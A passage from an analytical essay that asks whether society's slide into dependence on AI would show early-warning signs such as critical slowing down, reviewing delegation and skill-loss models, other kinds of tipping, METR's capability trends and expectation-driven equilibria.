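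| 0.92 | 3.7% | 0.013 | 0.06 |
| 0.925 (fold) | 5.2% | 0 | 0.05 |

Skills recover at a rate of about 0.05, which limits how fast the whole system recovers as long as delegation recovers faster. The slowest recovery rate therefore hardly changes up to b = 0.8, and most of its fall comes after b = 0.9. Delegation slows earlier, recovering half as fast at b = 0.8 as at b = 0.6, so fluctuations in AI use would give an earlier sign than skill tests. At the fold, about half of a sudden rise in AI use would die out, and the rest would persist because people had lost skill in the meantime.

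The model is also hard to match with an ordinary workplace. At the fold, only 5% of people use AI, and the share then climbs to more than 99%. No share between 5% and 95% is stable, so the model doesn't fit an occupation where use has settled at 30%. Frigerio and colleagues do find tipping from unaided work to partial use, but only when crowding is slight at first and becomes severe as AI spreads.

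In the simulations of individual people, lock-in is weaker when people rarely change how they work. Those who work without AI then stay skilled, whatever happens to the average skill level. The population may instead split into experts and people who depend on AI.

### Steady improvement and temporary price cuts

AI keeps changing while people adjust to it, so Lambiotte raised b from 0.1 to 1.2 at several speeds and later lowered it again, with 2% of choices made at random. If people compare notes once a week, the slowest rise takes about 70 years and the fastest about two.

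In the 70-year run, adoption passed one half at b = 0.86, soon after the fold at 0.82. In the two-year run, it passed one half only at b = 1.11, because AI keeps improving while the small group of random users grows. Adoption also lagged when b decreased, falling below one half at b = 0.45 in the slow run and at 0.19 in the fast one.

A fast rise in b leaves little time to notice any slowing. In the two-year run, b takes 22 weeks to go from 0.6 to the fold, only about four times as long as skills take to adapt. In the 70-year run, the same rise takes 14 years. Low adoption is no longer an equilibrium once b passes the fold, but people working unaided remain the majority for about another 29 weeks in the fast run and two or three years in the slow one. During that time, the usual figures would look much as before.

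Lambiotte also tested a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices. Starting with few AI users at b = 0.6, Lambiotte raised b to 1.2 for a limited time and then returned it to 0.6. After a boost of 15 weeks, all 20 simulated populations returned to low adoption. After 16 weeks, 30% stayed at high adoption, and after 17 weeks, all did. When fewer choices were random (0.5%), the boost had to last about 24 weeks.

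In this model, an AI company that sold below cost for four months could thus win customers who would stay after the price went back up. Critical slowing down would not warn of this, because at b = 0.6 the population is well short of the fold and recovers from small disturbances at its normal pace until the day the price falls.

### How quickly people lose skills

The four-month figure depends on how fast people forget. Lambiotte assumes a rate of 0.2 per week, at which people lose half of a skill in three and a half weeks. At 0.05 per week, the boost has to last 37 weeks instead of 16.

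Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, estimated rates of forgetting from four earlier studies:

| Skill | Finding | Period | Fitted rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Exam scores 17% below those of students without AI | Four sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | Doctors' detection of adenomas, a kind of growth in the bowel, down 21% once the AI was gone | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
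| Finding one's way | A decline of about 30%, inferred from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory | Three years | 0.01 per month |
| Flying | 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness | About 20 years | 0.002 per month |

In each case Park and colleagues fitted one number to one observation, so, as they acknowledge, the fit couldn't have failed. The observations also measure different things. Only the 19 endoscopists in the colonoscopy study clearly did worse at a task than they had recently done. The GPS figure comes from a correlation, and a 38% failure rate among pilots on a test doesn't show that pilots have lost 38% of their skill.

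The mathematics result comes from a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48% better than the control group in practice sessions, but 17% worse in a later closed-book exam. A version of GPT-4 with safeguards for learning improved practice performance even more and left no significant deficit in the exam. The experiment compared students with each other, not with their own earlier scores, so those with unrestricted access may have learned less rather than lost skills they already had. Slow learning and fast forgetting have different effects in Lambiotte's model.

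If people generally forget at the endoscopists' rate, about 0.02 per week, they take 35 weeks to lose half of a skill, ten times as long as Lambiotte assumes. In Lambiotte's simulations, the critical length of a boost fits a formula of 9.1 weeks plus 1.4 divided by the weekly rate of forgetting. At the endoscopists' rate, this formula gives about 79 weeks, but that is an extrapolation, because the slowest rate simulated was 0.05. A year and a half of cheap AI is still quite possible, but people would have more time to notice what is happening.

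Park and colleagues also fitted their equation for skill to the mathematics scores of 15 countries in the international PISA tests from 2003 to 2022. With three parameters, it accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores. However, they substituted each country's internet use for delegation and took it as given. When delegation comes from outside the model, the skill equation has only one stable level, so the good fit is no evidence for a second one. The data also end in the year ChatGPT came out. Park and colleagues agree that the evidence so far supports only the rates of skill loss, not bistability or a critical threshold.

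### Tipping only at perfect AI

In the full model of Park and colleagues, delegation responds to skill. Human skill H grows through practice on the tasks that people keep, and decays on the tasks that they delegate. Learning also requires some existing skill, so people who have lost everything relearn extremely slowly. The share D of tasks that people delegate follows

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

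where K is the capability of AI, γ measures how strongly people react to the gap between AI and themselves, and δ is the strength of social pressure. Delegation grows when AI is better than people, and faster when many already delegate.

If people have full skill and delegate nothing, a small amount of delegation dies out at the rate γ(1 − K). This recovery slows steadily as AI improves and stops at K = 1, where AI equals the best human performance. There the full-skill state becomes unstable, exchanging stability with another equilibrium, and people slide into complete dependence.

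Complete dependence, with no skill and full delegation, is stable at every value of K, so making AI worse would never bring people back from it. Even at K = 0, where AI can't do anything, social pressure alone would keep everyone delegating. Lambiotte's population, which has no such pressure, does return once the benefit of AI is low enough.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 individuals with random disturbances. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. The steepest drop came around K = 0.85, well before the bifurcation. They compare this early drop to noise-induced tipping, in which random disturbances push people into the other basin while their own state is still stable. The recovery rate at K = 0.85 is still 30% of its value at K = 0.5, so an analyst who extrapolated it to zero would expect the collapse later than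 it happens.

The figure of 0.85 may depend partly on where people begin, as well as on noise. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and 10% of their tasks delegated. If K is above 0.8, AI is better than the average person from the first step, so delegation rises even without noise. When Park and colleagues started their equations closer to the state of full skill, at a skill of 0.95 and 2% delegation, skill stayed high for every K below 1.

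To relate K to real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four professional benchmarks by those of human experts. The ratio averaged 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1. They regard these figures as upper bounds because benchmarks can overstate competence in real work. Even so, the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was not slow, since it covered about two thirds of the remaining distance to K = 1.

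Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, reach a similar result for a single learner. The learner's skill θ grows with practice and decays with delegation. The share p of tasks that the learner delegates follows

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

where a is the skill of the AI and κ the speed at which habits change. The two squares measure how far the learner and the AI fall short of perfect work, so delegation rises when the AI falls less short.

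Huang and Vishnoi prove that whenever a lies between 0 and 1, the learner has two stable states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. If they hold delegation fixed, only one stable level of skill remains. So the second state arises because the learner adjusts delegation in response to results, and forgetting alone wouldn't produce it.

Near full skill, delegation recovers at the rate κ(1 − a)². With κ = 3, this rate is 0.75 at a = 0.5, 0.12 at a = 0.8 and 0.03 at a = 0.9, and it reaches zero only when the AI is perfect. A record of skill would be less useful than a record of delegation, because skill has no fixed recovery rate near its maximum for the indicators to track. The remaining gap in skill shrinks at a rate proportional to its square, so a gap of 10% takes about 10 units of time to halve and a gap of 5% takes about 20. This slowdown occurs however good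 the AI is.

Better AI also moves the boundary between the two basins. Suppose a student with a skill of 0.5 delegates 30% of the homework. If the AI also has a skill of 0.5, and skill decays at Huang and Vishnoi's default rate, the boundary at this level of skill is at one third. The student is just below it and eventually gives up AI. If the AI has a skill of 0.9, the boundary is below 6% and the same student ends up dependent. Both stable states are the same in the two cases. A test for slowing around an equilibrium can't detect the student's change of course, because the student hasn't yet reached either state.

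### A smooth curve, a fold, a cycle and an epidemic

Not every model said to contain a threshold has one. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human cognition H, data quality Q and AI model capability M. People lose cognition in proportion to u, the share of their thinking that they offload. Human cognition improves the data and good data improve the models, while AI-generated content harms both. Wu and colleagues state that the high-capability equilibrium becomes unstable at a critical value of u.

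In the version that they simulate, all three equations are linear, so their stability is easy to check. H returns to equilibrium at the rate bu, where b is here the strength of the loss through offloading. For Q and M together, the two numbers that decide stability are

trace = −fβαu and determinant = edαu

where the other letters are positive constants. A negative trace and a positive determinant mean that every deviation dies out. This holds for every u above zero, so the only equilibrium never loses its stability. Wu and colleagues located their threshold at the point where the equilibrium value of Q changes most steeply, and that is only the steepest part of a smooth curve. Human cognition even recovers faster as u rises, which is the opposite of critical slowing down.

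The model of Jolakoski and colleagues does have a fold. In it, fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallised intelligence (knowledge from experience) support each other, and AI changes the strength of these links. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge enough, the healthy equilibrium meets an unstable one and both disappear. They found that the recovery rate falls with the distance to the fold raised to the power 0.462, close to the exponent of 0.5 in the worked example of a fold.

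This fold appears only if AI at full strength cancels at least 123% of what reasoning contributes to knowledge, so good reasoning would have to end up reducing what people know. The model also has no second stable state beyond the fold, because no equilibrium with positive knowledge exists there. Recovery is slow even without AI, since a disturbance takes about 20 years to shrink to 37% of its size with the baseline values. Jolakoski and colleagues say their model would need random fluctuations and differences between people before anyone could use the slowing for monitoring.

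With other parameter values, the same model begins to oscillate. If AI makes knowledge a hindrance to fresh reasoning and weakens the force that stabilises reasoning, deviations take longer and longer to die out, and eventually persist. Reasoning and knowledge then rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle. An analyst would see slowing before this transition too, although no equilibrium disappears and nothing becomes irreversible. The cycle takes fluid reasoning down to 8.6 on a scale where the average is 100, so it's best regarded as a mathematical possibility.

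In *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026), Ricard Solé, Michael Levin and seven co-authors model reliance on AI as an epidemic. People in the model move between not using language models, using them, and persistently depending on them. Social transmission, recovery and collective reinforcement can together produce tipping points and lock-in.

The simplest epidemic equation shows why reinforcement matters. Let x be the share of dependent users, τ the rate of transmission and g the rate of recovery from dependence. Then

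dx/dt = τx(1 − x) − gx.

As τ approaches g, small outbreaks take longer to die out. Once τ exceeds g, the share of dependent users rises gradually from zero. If dependent users also make transmission easier, for example by multiplying τ by 1 + 3x, the share instead jumps from zero to two thirds when τ reaches g, and returns to zero only when τ falls below 0.75g. In both cases, a population without dependent users recovers from small outbreaks at the rate g − τ, so slower recovery can't distinguish a coming jump from a gradual rise.

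### How far the tipping follows from the assumptions

| Model | Transition | Recovery rate beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Lambiotte | Fold, given some random choices | Falls to zero at the fold, but a fast rise leaves little time to see it |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Fold, if skill loss outweighs crowding | Falls to zero, mostly just before the fold |
| Park and colleagues | Swap of stability at K = 1, simulated collapse near 0.85 | Falls steadily, but is well above zero at the simulated collapse |
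| Huang and Vishnoi | Two stable states until AI is perfect, with a moving boundary | Falls to zero for delegation only at perfect AI |
| Wu and colleagues | None, a smooth decline | Rises for human cognition |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | Fold or oscillation, depending on the values | Falls to zero in both cases |
| *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* | Tipping with lock-in | Falls to zero in the simplest equation of this type |

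In the games of Lambiotte and of Frigerio and colleagues, and in the models of Park and colleagues and of Huang and Vishnoi, people delegate more when AI does better than they do unaided, and delegating makes their unaided work worse. A model with this feedback loop and nothing to oppose it will almost automatically have two stable states, so the agreement among these four is weak evidence that society has two stable states. Whether it does depends on how strong the loop is compared with the forces against it.

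One such force is that people often need skill to use AI well. For example, a lawyer who has lost the skill of reading contracts no longer notices when an AI system has misread one. Suppose a fraction w of a person's own skill also adds to the value of their AI-assisted work. In the equations of Frigerio and colleagues, the condition for two stable states then changes from 1 − c > 8m to 1 − w − c > 8m. With their values for c and m, two stable states, and therefore a tipping point, remain possible until w reaches about 0.73.

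Whether there is a tipping point also depends on how often people reconsider. In Lambiotte's model with 2% random choices, two stable states exist only if twice the rate of relearning, divided by the rate of reconsidering, is below about 8.5. This ratio is 0.4 for people who reconsider every week and relearn in about five weeks. For an office that reviews its use of AI once a year and whose staff relearn just as fast, it is about 21, so the second stable state doesn't exist. If relearning takes ten times as long, the office's ratio is 2.1 and the second state exists again. Mild crowding would nearly remove it, because it lowers the limit to about 2.7. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for any occupation.

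In the models, the tipping point is also at or below the level at which AI matches a fully skilled person. By Park and colleagues' measure, GPT-4 had reached that level on medical licensing questions by March 2023. For tasks where AI really is better than every expert, their model no longer has a high-skill state, so any slowing would have had to appear before that state disappeared.

Lambiotte's boost runs suggest a way to test for two stable states without waiting for a collapse. If there are two stable states, AI use should fall back after a short period of low prices but stay high after a long one, even though the price returns to the same level. The unaided skill of the people who kept working without AI should also be a better predictor than everyone's average skill of which groups return to lower AI use.

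## Which losses of influence would give no warning?

People can lose influence without any fold, even if delegation has two stable states. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that the usual indicators suit one kind of abrupt change, in which a slowly changing parameter weakens the stability of an equilibrium. They add that ecosystems can tip in at least three other ways: random disturbances can push a system out of a stable state, one large shock can do the same, and conditions can change faster than the system can follow. Influence can also decline steadily, without any abrupt change.

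### Smooth drift

In smooth drift, a single equilibrium moves but never loses its stability. Suppose we could measure human influence h on a scale from 0 to 100, and that cheaper AI lowers its equilibrium value h* by 3 points a year. If disturbances die out at a rate of 1 per year, then

dh/dt = −(h − h*).

Influence falls from 80 to 20 in twenty years, staying 3 points above the falling equilibrium. A strike or an election may push it off this path, but throughout the decline, the deviation shrinks to 37% of its size within a year. The lag-1 autocorrelation of yearly figures therefore stays at 0.37, and the variance doesn't change either.

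In the general adoption model, if people ignore one another's choices (J = 0), the recovery rate is 1 at every share, so delegation could climb from 5% to 95% while both indicators stayed flat. The trend would be easy to see in the raw data, but analysts subtract it before they calculate the indicators.

Autocorrelation and variance could even fall as people lose influence. Suppose that AI systems in a purchasing department correct late deliveries and budget overruns twice as fast as the staff did. If the recovery rate rises from 1 to 2, the autocorrelation drops from 0.37 to 0.14 and the variance halves. An analyst would correctly conclude that the department had become more resilient, but its staff may have less say in what it buys.

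Smooth drift is reversible in principle, because the equilibrium would move back if AI became worse or more expensive. But if AI only gets better and cheaper, the control parameter moves in one direction, and a loss of influence could last indefinitely without any tipping point. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is compatible with this, because competition can make human labour a little less necessary every year without a second stable state.

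When an equilibrium moves quickly, drift can look like tipping. Boettiger and colleagues give the example of Pacific krill, whose numbers changed so suddenly that researchers described the changes as shifts between regimes. A later analysis suggested that the krill were closely following changes in the ocean connected with El Niño. A sudden rise in delegation after the release of a much better model could also be drift, with people adjusting quickly to what the new model can do.

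### Noise-induced tipping

A ball can also leave a valley that hasn't changed shape. In noise-induced tipping, random shocks happen to push in the same direction often enough to carry it over the hilltop. For the equation dx/dt = a − x², the height of the landscape at x is x³/3 − ax. The hilltop at −√a is 4a^(3/2)/3 higher than the valley floor at √a, and the ground curves equally sharply at both, by 2√a. With shocks of strength s, the average wait until the ball escapes is approximately

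(2π/curvature) × exp(2 × height/s²) = (π/√a) × exp(8a^(3/2)/(3s²)).

At a = 1, the recovery rate is 2, and the formula gives these values:

| Shock strength s | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Mean escape time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.14 | about 10¹¹⁶ |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.14 | about 135,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.1225 | 0.14 | about 725 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | about 45 |

Raising the shock strength from 0.7 to 1 cuts the average time to tipping by a factor of sixteen but leaves the recovery rate at 2. The formula is most accurate for weak shocks, but exact integration gives similar values for the last two escape times, about 775 and 52.

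The variance does double between those two rows, and a hundred observations at each level would be enough to show it. But an analyst who correctly attributed the rise to stronger shocks would be wrong to dismiss it, because the stronger shocks are the danger.

An analyst who took the variance seriously would learn the odds of tipping but not the date. With a mean escape time of 45, the chance of tipping within the next ten units of time is about 20%, however long the system has survived. The system would probably tip before anyone had collected the hundred observations. Similarly, in Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's model of the Atlantic current, the average wait for noise-induced tipping becomes shorter close to the fold than the 50-year window they use to compute the indicators.

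Some abrupt climate changes may have come without warning. Boettiger and colleagues describe a study of 25 such changes during the last glacial period, which found no slowing beforehand in detailed ice-core records. The study attributed the changes to random fluctuations within the climate, although another group later disagreed.

In an industry that delegates to AI, the shocks might be new models, scandals and court rulings. In the adoption model with βJ = 6 and βb = −3, the share of firms using AI is stable at 7% and 93%, with an unstable equilibrium at 50%. Suppose each new AI model leads more firms to try AI than the last one did, but most of them return to their old methods as quickly as before. The swings then get wider while the recovery rate stays the same, and a few popular releases in quick succession could push the share past 50%.

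The escape formula assumes Gaussian shocks, which follow a bell curve and are almost never very large. *Early warning signs for tipping points in systems with non-Gaussian α-stable noise* (Layritz, Rammig and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual indicators also assume Gaussian shocks, and that many ecological systems violate this assumption. Except in the Gaussian special case, α-stable noise includes occasional enormous shocks and has infinite variance. A sample's variance then depends mostly on its largest shock, so it is a poor indicator of the recovery rate.

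### A single large shock

A single event can cause a loss of influence without warning. Suppose that in the same model, with 7% of decisions delegated, a war takes away so many civil servants that ministries hand 55% of their decisions to AI. After the war, the share rises to 93% instead of returning to 7%, because it is already in the other basin of attraction. If the ministries had stopped at 45%, the share would have fallen again. The recovery rate before the war was 0.61 in both cases, so it couldn't have shown which outcome would follow.

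Boettiger and colleagues describe lakes that contain both an invasive water fern and the weevils that eat it. Floods repeatedly switch these lakes between having little fern and having a lot. Because the floods come from outside the lakes, we shouldn't expect critical slowing down before a switch.

Slowing may still show how large a shock the system could absorb. As AI improves in the model, the stable and the unstable share approach each other:

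| Private benefit βb | Stable share | Unstable share | Shock needed to tip | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 7% | 50% | 43 percentage points | 0.61 |
| −2.8 | 10% | 40% | 30 percentage points | 0.46 |
| −2.65 | 14% | 30% | 16 percentage points | 0.27 |

An analyst who saw the recovery rate fall by half could say that a smaller war would now be enough to cause tipping, but couldn't predict the war itself. This inference holds only if there is a fold ahead, because the recovery rate can fall in the same way on a smooth S-curve.

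A law could remove the low state. Suppose parliament makes firms liable for mistakes by their employees but not for mistakes by AI, and βb jumps from −3 to −2.5. The fold is at −2.58, so the low state disappears on the day the law takes effect. The system spends no time near the fold beforehand, so it has no chance to slow down. Lambiotte's temporary price cut is a similar jump that lasts just long enough for the system to leave the low state.

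The shock may also come from another part of society that is tipping. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) models a slow system that influences a faster one. Once the slow system passes its tipping point, it changes quickly and can tip the faster system while it is still changing. The warning time for the faster system is then typically only about as long as the slow system's collapse. For example, wages might change slowly for thirty years and then collapse over five. If a political party that depends on union dues collapsed as a result, indicators computed from the party's finances might give a few years' notice, but not thirty.

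### Rate-induced tipping

A system can tip because conditions change too fast, even if it could cope with any fixed level of them. The equation

dx/dt = (x + L)² − m

shows how. Let L be the capability of AI and −x an institution's capacity to check its work, on the same scale, so that x + L is the AI's lead over the institution. The constant m is the highest speed at which the institution can learn. Because a square is never negative, its capacity can't grow faster than m.

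If AI stops improving at any level, the institution has a stable equilibrium at x = −L − √m and an unstable one at x = −L + √m. The recovery rate at the stable one is 2√m, which doesn't depend on L. Therefore, no level of AI capability is a tipping point.

Now let L rise at a constant rate r, and write y for the lead x + L. The lead changes as the institution learns and as AI improves, so

dy/dt = y² − m + r = y² − (m − r).

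The lead has a stable equilibrium only while r is below m. It sits at −√(m − r), where the institution stays slightly ahead and the recovery rate is 2√(m − r). If r stays above m, AI improves faster than the institution can learn, and the institution eventually loses control even if AI starts out very weak.

Whether slowing precedes this depends on how r changes. With m = 1 and a steady r of 0.5, the recovery rate stays at 1.41 while AI keeps improving. If a breakthrough then suddenly raises r to 1.5 and keeps it there, the institution falls behind without its recovery slowing first. If r instead rises slowly, m − r plays the role of a in the equation dx/dt = a − x², so the recovery rate falls and both indicators rise. The model therefore does have a fold, but its control parameter is the speed of AI progress rather than the level.

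In 2016, Paul Ritchie and Jan Sieber studied this kind of system with random noise and a drift that first speeds up and then slows down. Variance and autocorrelation rose, but they peaked some time after the drift was fastest. *Early warning indicators capture catastrophic transitions* by Arumugam, Lutscher and Guichard (2024) also reports that indicators can detect transitions driven by the rate of environmental change. Rate-induced tipping can therefore give warning, but only if the drift accelerates slowly enough for the system to keep settling along the way.

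A short burst of progress may be harmless even if r exceeds m for a while. Suppose m = 1 and AI has been standing still, then improves by 3 in total. If this takes two units of time, r is 1.5, and the institution falls behind but then recovers. If it takes one unit, the institution never catches up. A total improvement of less than 2 is harmless at any speed, because the institution is still in the basin of attraction of the new equilibrium when AI stops improving.

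The last condition is a general one. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) calls a state basin unstable if it lies outside the basin that its own equilibrium will have after conditions change. The system follows its equilibrium when conditions change slowly, but a fast change leaves it outside the new basin. In the paper's simplest model, outside conditions move 80% of the way to a fold and stop. The system keeps up at one speed and tips at three times that speed, although the original kind of equilibrium still exists at the end of both runs.

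Ritchie and colleagues found the same behaviour in three more detailed models. In a model of plants and the animals that eat them, both species survive a slow change in the environment, but a fast change of the same size leaves only plants. In a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a slow increase in fresh water weakens the current slightly, but a fast one stops it. In a model of a power grid, demand that rises too quickly causes a blackout at a level the grid could have supplied if demand had risen slowly.

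British grid controllers came close to such a blackout in 1990, during England's World Cup semi-final. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the controllers had prepared for high demand after the match but not for extra time and penalties. When the match ended, they had too little time to react because of how fast demand rose, not how high it peaked.

Going back quickly can be dangerous too. In what Ritchie and colleagues call return tipping, a system approaches a fold, somebody reverses the outside conditions to save it, and the speed of the reversal makes it tip. In other cases, only a fast reversal saves the system. A hospital that notices its doctors' diagnostic skills declining might withdraw its AI overnight. If the doctors can't cope, the hospital may bring the AI back and be less willing to try again, whereas a gradual withdrawal would have given the doctors time to practise.

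### When the warning comes after the threshold

A warning of an ordinary tipping point can also come late if conditions change fast. In *Early warnings are too late when parameters change rapidly*, Radhakrishnan, Pavithran and colleagues (2025) tested whether an operator could use a warning to stop a real system from tipping. They blew air through a metre-long tube containing an electrically heated wire mesh. With enough heat, the tube changes abruptly from near silence to a loud, steady tone. The same kind of instability can damage rockets and gas turbines.

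Their control parameter was the heater voltage. When they raised it very slowly, the tone began at 2.18 volts, and when they lowered it again, the tone stopped only at 1.95 volts. Between these voltages, the tube can be either silent or loud. The quiet state loses stability to an oscillation rather than at a fold, but its recovery rate falls to zero as it would at a fold.

For the warning, they used the Hurst exponent, which measures how fluctuations grow with the length of the stretch of data. It lay between 0.4 and 0.6 in the quiet tube and approached zero once the tone had set in. A computer recalculated it every 0.2 seconds and raised an alert when it fell below 0.2. The 2024 preprint gives these results:

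| Rise in voltage | When the alerts came | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 millivolts per second | Before 2.18 volts | Hold the voltage steady | The tube stayed quiet |
| 30 millivolts per second | Between 2.31 and 2.41 volts | Cut the voltage to 1.96 volts | Worked in 76 of 100 trials |
| 80 millivolts per second | Between 2.46 and 2.66 volts | Cut the voltage to 1.96 volts | Worked in 6 of 100 trials |

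In the two faster series, the alerts came after the tube had already passed its threshold, so holding the voltage steady would no longer have helped. The tube was still quiet only because the tone takes time to build up. Cutting the voltage sharply during that delay could still prevent the tone if the alert came early enough, but it failed in the trials with the latest alerts. Once the tone had set in, Radhakrishnan and colleagues could stop it only by lowering the voltage below 1.95 volts.

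An indicator can be very accurate and still warn too late. At 30 and 80 millivolts per second, the Hurst exponent distinguished the quiet state from the approach to the tone almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.99 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but the alerts still came too late. Setting the alert threshold at 0.3 instead of 0.2 gave earlier alerts, but many were false.

The voltage didn't change fast by everyday standards. In the unheated tube, a disturbance dies out at a rate of 13 per second, which is a recovery time of about 0.08 seconds. At 30 millivolts per second, the voltage takes 7.7 seconds to go from 1.95 to 2.18 volts, or about 100 recovery times, and that was too fast for a warning before the threshold. At 2 millivolts per second, the same change takes about 1,500 recovery times. The numbers would differ in another system, but a change may have to be very slow relative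 to the recovery time to give a warning.

*Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* examines a case from human society, testing whether indicators could have warned European countries of the second wave. Most indicators didn't rise reliably, and many fell sharply. Simulations suggested that this was because infections had too little time to settle after the first wave before changes in behaviour brought on the second. Some indicators, such as the average number of cases, did well in the simulations even under these conditions, but not in the real data.

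### The pace of AI and the pace of institutions

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

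Institutions run on much slower schedules. Many public offices set their budgets once a year, many parliaments sit for four or five years, and a medical degree takes at least as long. At METR's pace, the time horizon grows tenfold between two annual budgets and about ten-thousandfold between two elections four years apart. If an institution needs a year to recover from a disturbance, and AI goes from slightly useful to better than the staff in three years, the transition lasts only three recovery times, whereas the heated tube's warning came too late even with a hundred.

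The pace may itself be increasing. METR also studied how much AI speeds up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, which makes the evidence hard to assess from outside. In the equation with L and m, a gradual rise in r produces slowing. If r doubles within a year or two, an institution that needs a year to recover has little time to show that slowing.

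The doubling time looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

We know much less about how a longer time horizon changes the benefit of delegating. In the adoption model, the low state disappears after βb has risen from −3.24 to −2.58. If each doubling of the time horizon added 0.1 to βb, that rise would take two years. If each doubling added 0.01, it would take twenty, and an industry that adjusts within a few months would have plenty of time to settle. Some doublings may also add more than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed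 results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's tasks also differ from much of the work in a ministry or a court. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

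The problem remains even when adoption is slow. If AI improves quickly and an institution changes slowly, the institution may pass its tipping point while its daily work still looks normal, as happened with the tube and in Lambiotte's fast simulation. The delay before its work visibly changes helps only if someone can act in that time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a power supply that could cut the voltage within 20 milliseconds. A government that wanted to restrict AI or make it more expensive would usually have to pass a law first.

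## Do people who look ahead remove the warning?

Unlike lakes and ocean currents, people respond to what they think others will do next as well as to present conditions. This gives a society another way to leave a stable equilibrium, because news can change many people's expectations at once. A society could therefore abandon an equilibrium to which it was returning quickly the day before, even if no price or technology had changed.

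Bank runs are the standard example. In 1983, the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig used a simple model to show how a sound bank can fail simply because its customers expect it to. Suppose 100 people each deposit €100, and the bank lends the money out. The loans earn 50% interest if the bank holds them to the end and none if it recalls them early. Each depositor may withdraw €110 at any time. If only the 25 people who need cash withdraw, the others get €145 each by waiting. If everyone tries to withdraw, the money runs out after 90 people, and anyone who waited would get nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, and ordinary withdrawals would look the same before either one.

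A profession could suffer a run too. Students who expect clients to stop hiring human translators will train for something else, and a few years later the clients may find nobody to hire.

### History or expectations

Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, studied whether the past or expectations determine which of two equilibria is reached. In his model, workers choose between two sectors, one of which becomes more productive as more people work in it. The same equations can describe firms deciding whether to automate.

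Let x be the share of an industry's work that firms have automated. Automated work earns β(x − x*) more per year than the same work done by people, so it loses money below the break-even share x* and makes money above it. Let q be the present value of all these future gains and losses, discounted at the rate r. Moving work faster costs more, and firms speed up until moving one more task costs as much as it is worth. This gives

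dx/dt = γq

where γ is higher if adjustment is cheap. The value q changes according to

dq/dt = rq − β(x − x*)

because the return on automated work, rq, consists of this year's earnings plus any rise in value.

If firms cared only about current earnings, automation would spread from any share above x* and die out from any share below it. Expectations can override this starting point only if

r² < 4βγ.

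The condition comes from the system's two growth rates, [r ± √(r² − 4βγ)]/2. When the square root is real, paths lead steadily away from x*, and the initial share determines the outcome. When it is imaginary, the paths to zero and to full automation form two interlocking spirals around x*. The spirals share a range of x values that Krugman calls the overlap. Inside it, firms' expectations about whether automation will spread or fade are self-fulfilling.

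For a numerical case, measure all amounts in the yearly cost of having people do the work. Suppose automated work earns 20% less than human work if nobody else automates and 20% more if everybody does. Then β = 0.4 and x* = 50%. At a discount rate of 10%, an overlap exists if γ is above 0.01/1.6 = 0.00625. Solving the equations for its width gives:

| Adjustment speed γ | Overlap at a 10% discount rate | Overlap at a 30% discount rate |
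|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | None | None |
| 0.02 | 40% to 60% | None |
| 0.05 | 16% to 84% | None |
| 0.1 | 0% to 100% | 48% to 52% |

A γ of 0.05 means that firms move 5% of all work per year when automating a task is worth one year of its present cost. With this γ and a 10% discount rate, an industry that has automated 20% of its work could either automate more or return to human work. Automated work currently earns 12% less than human work, but firms will accept the loss if they expect the rest of the industry to automate too.

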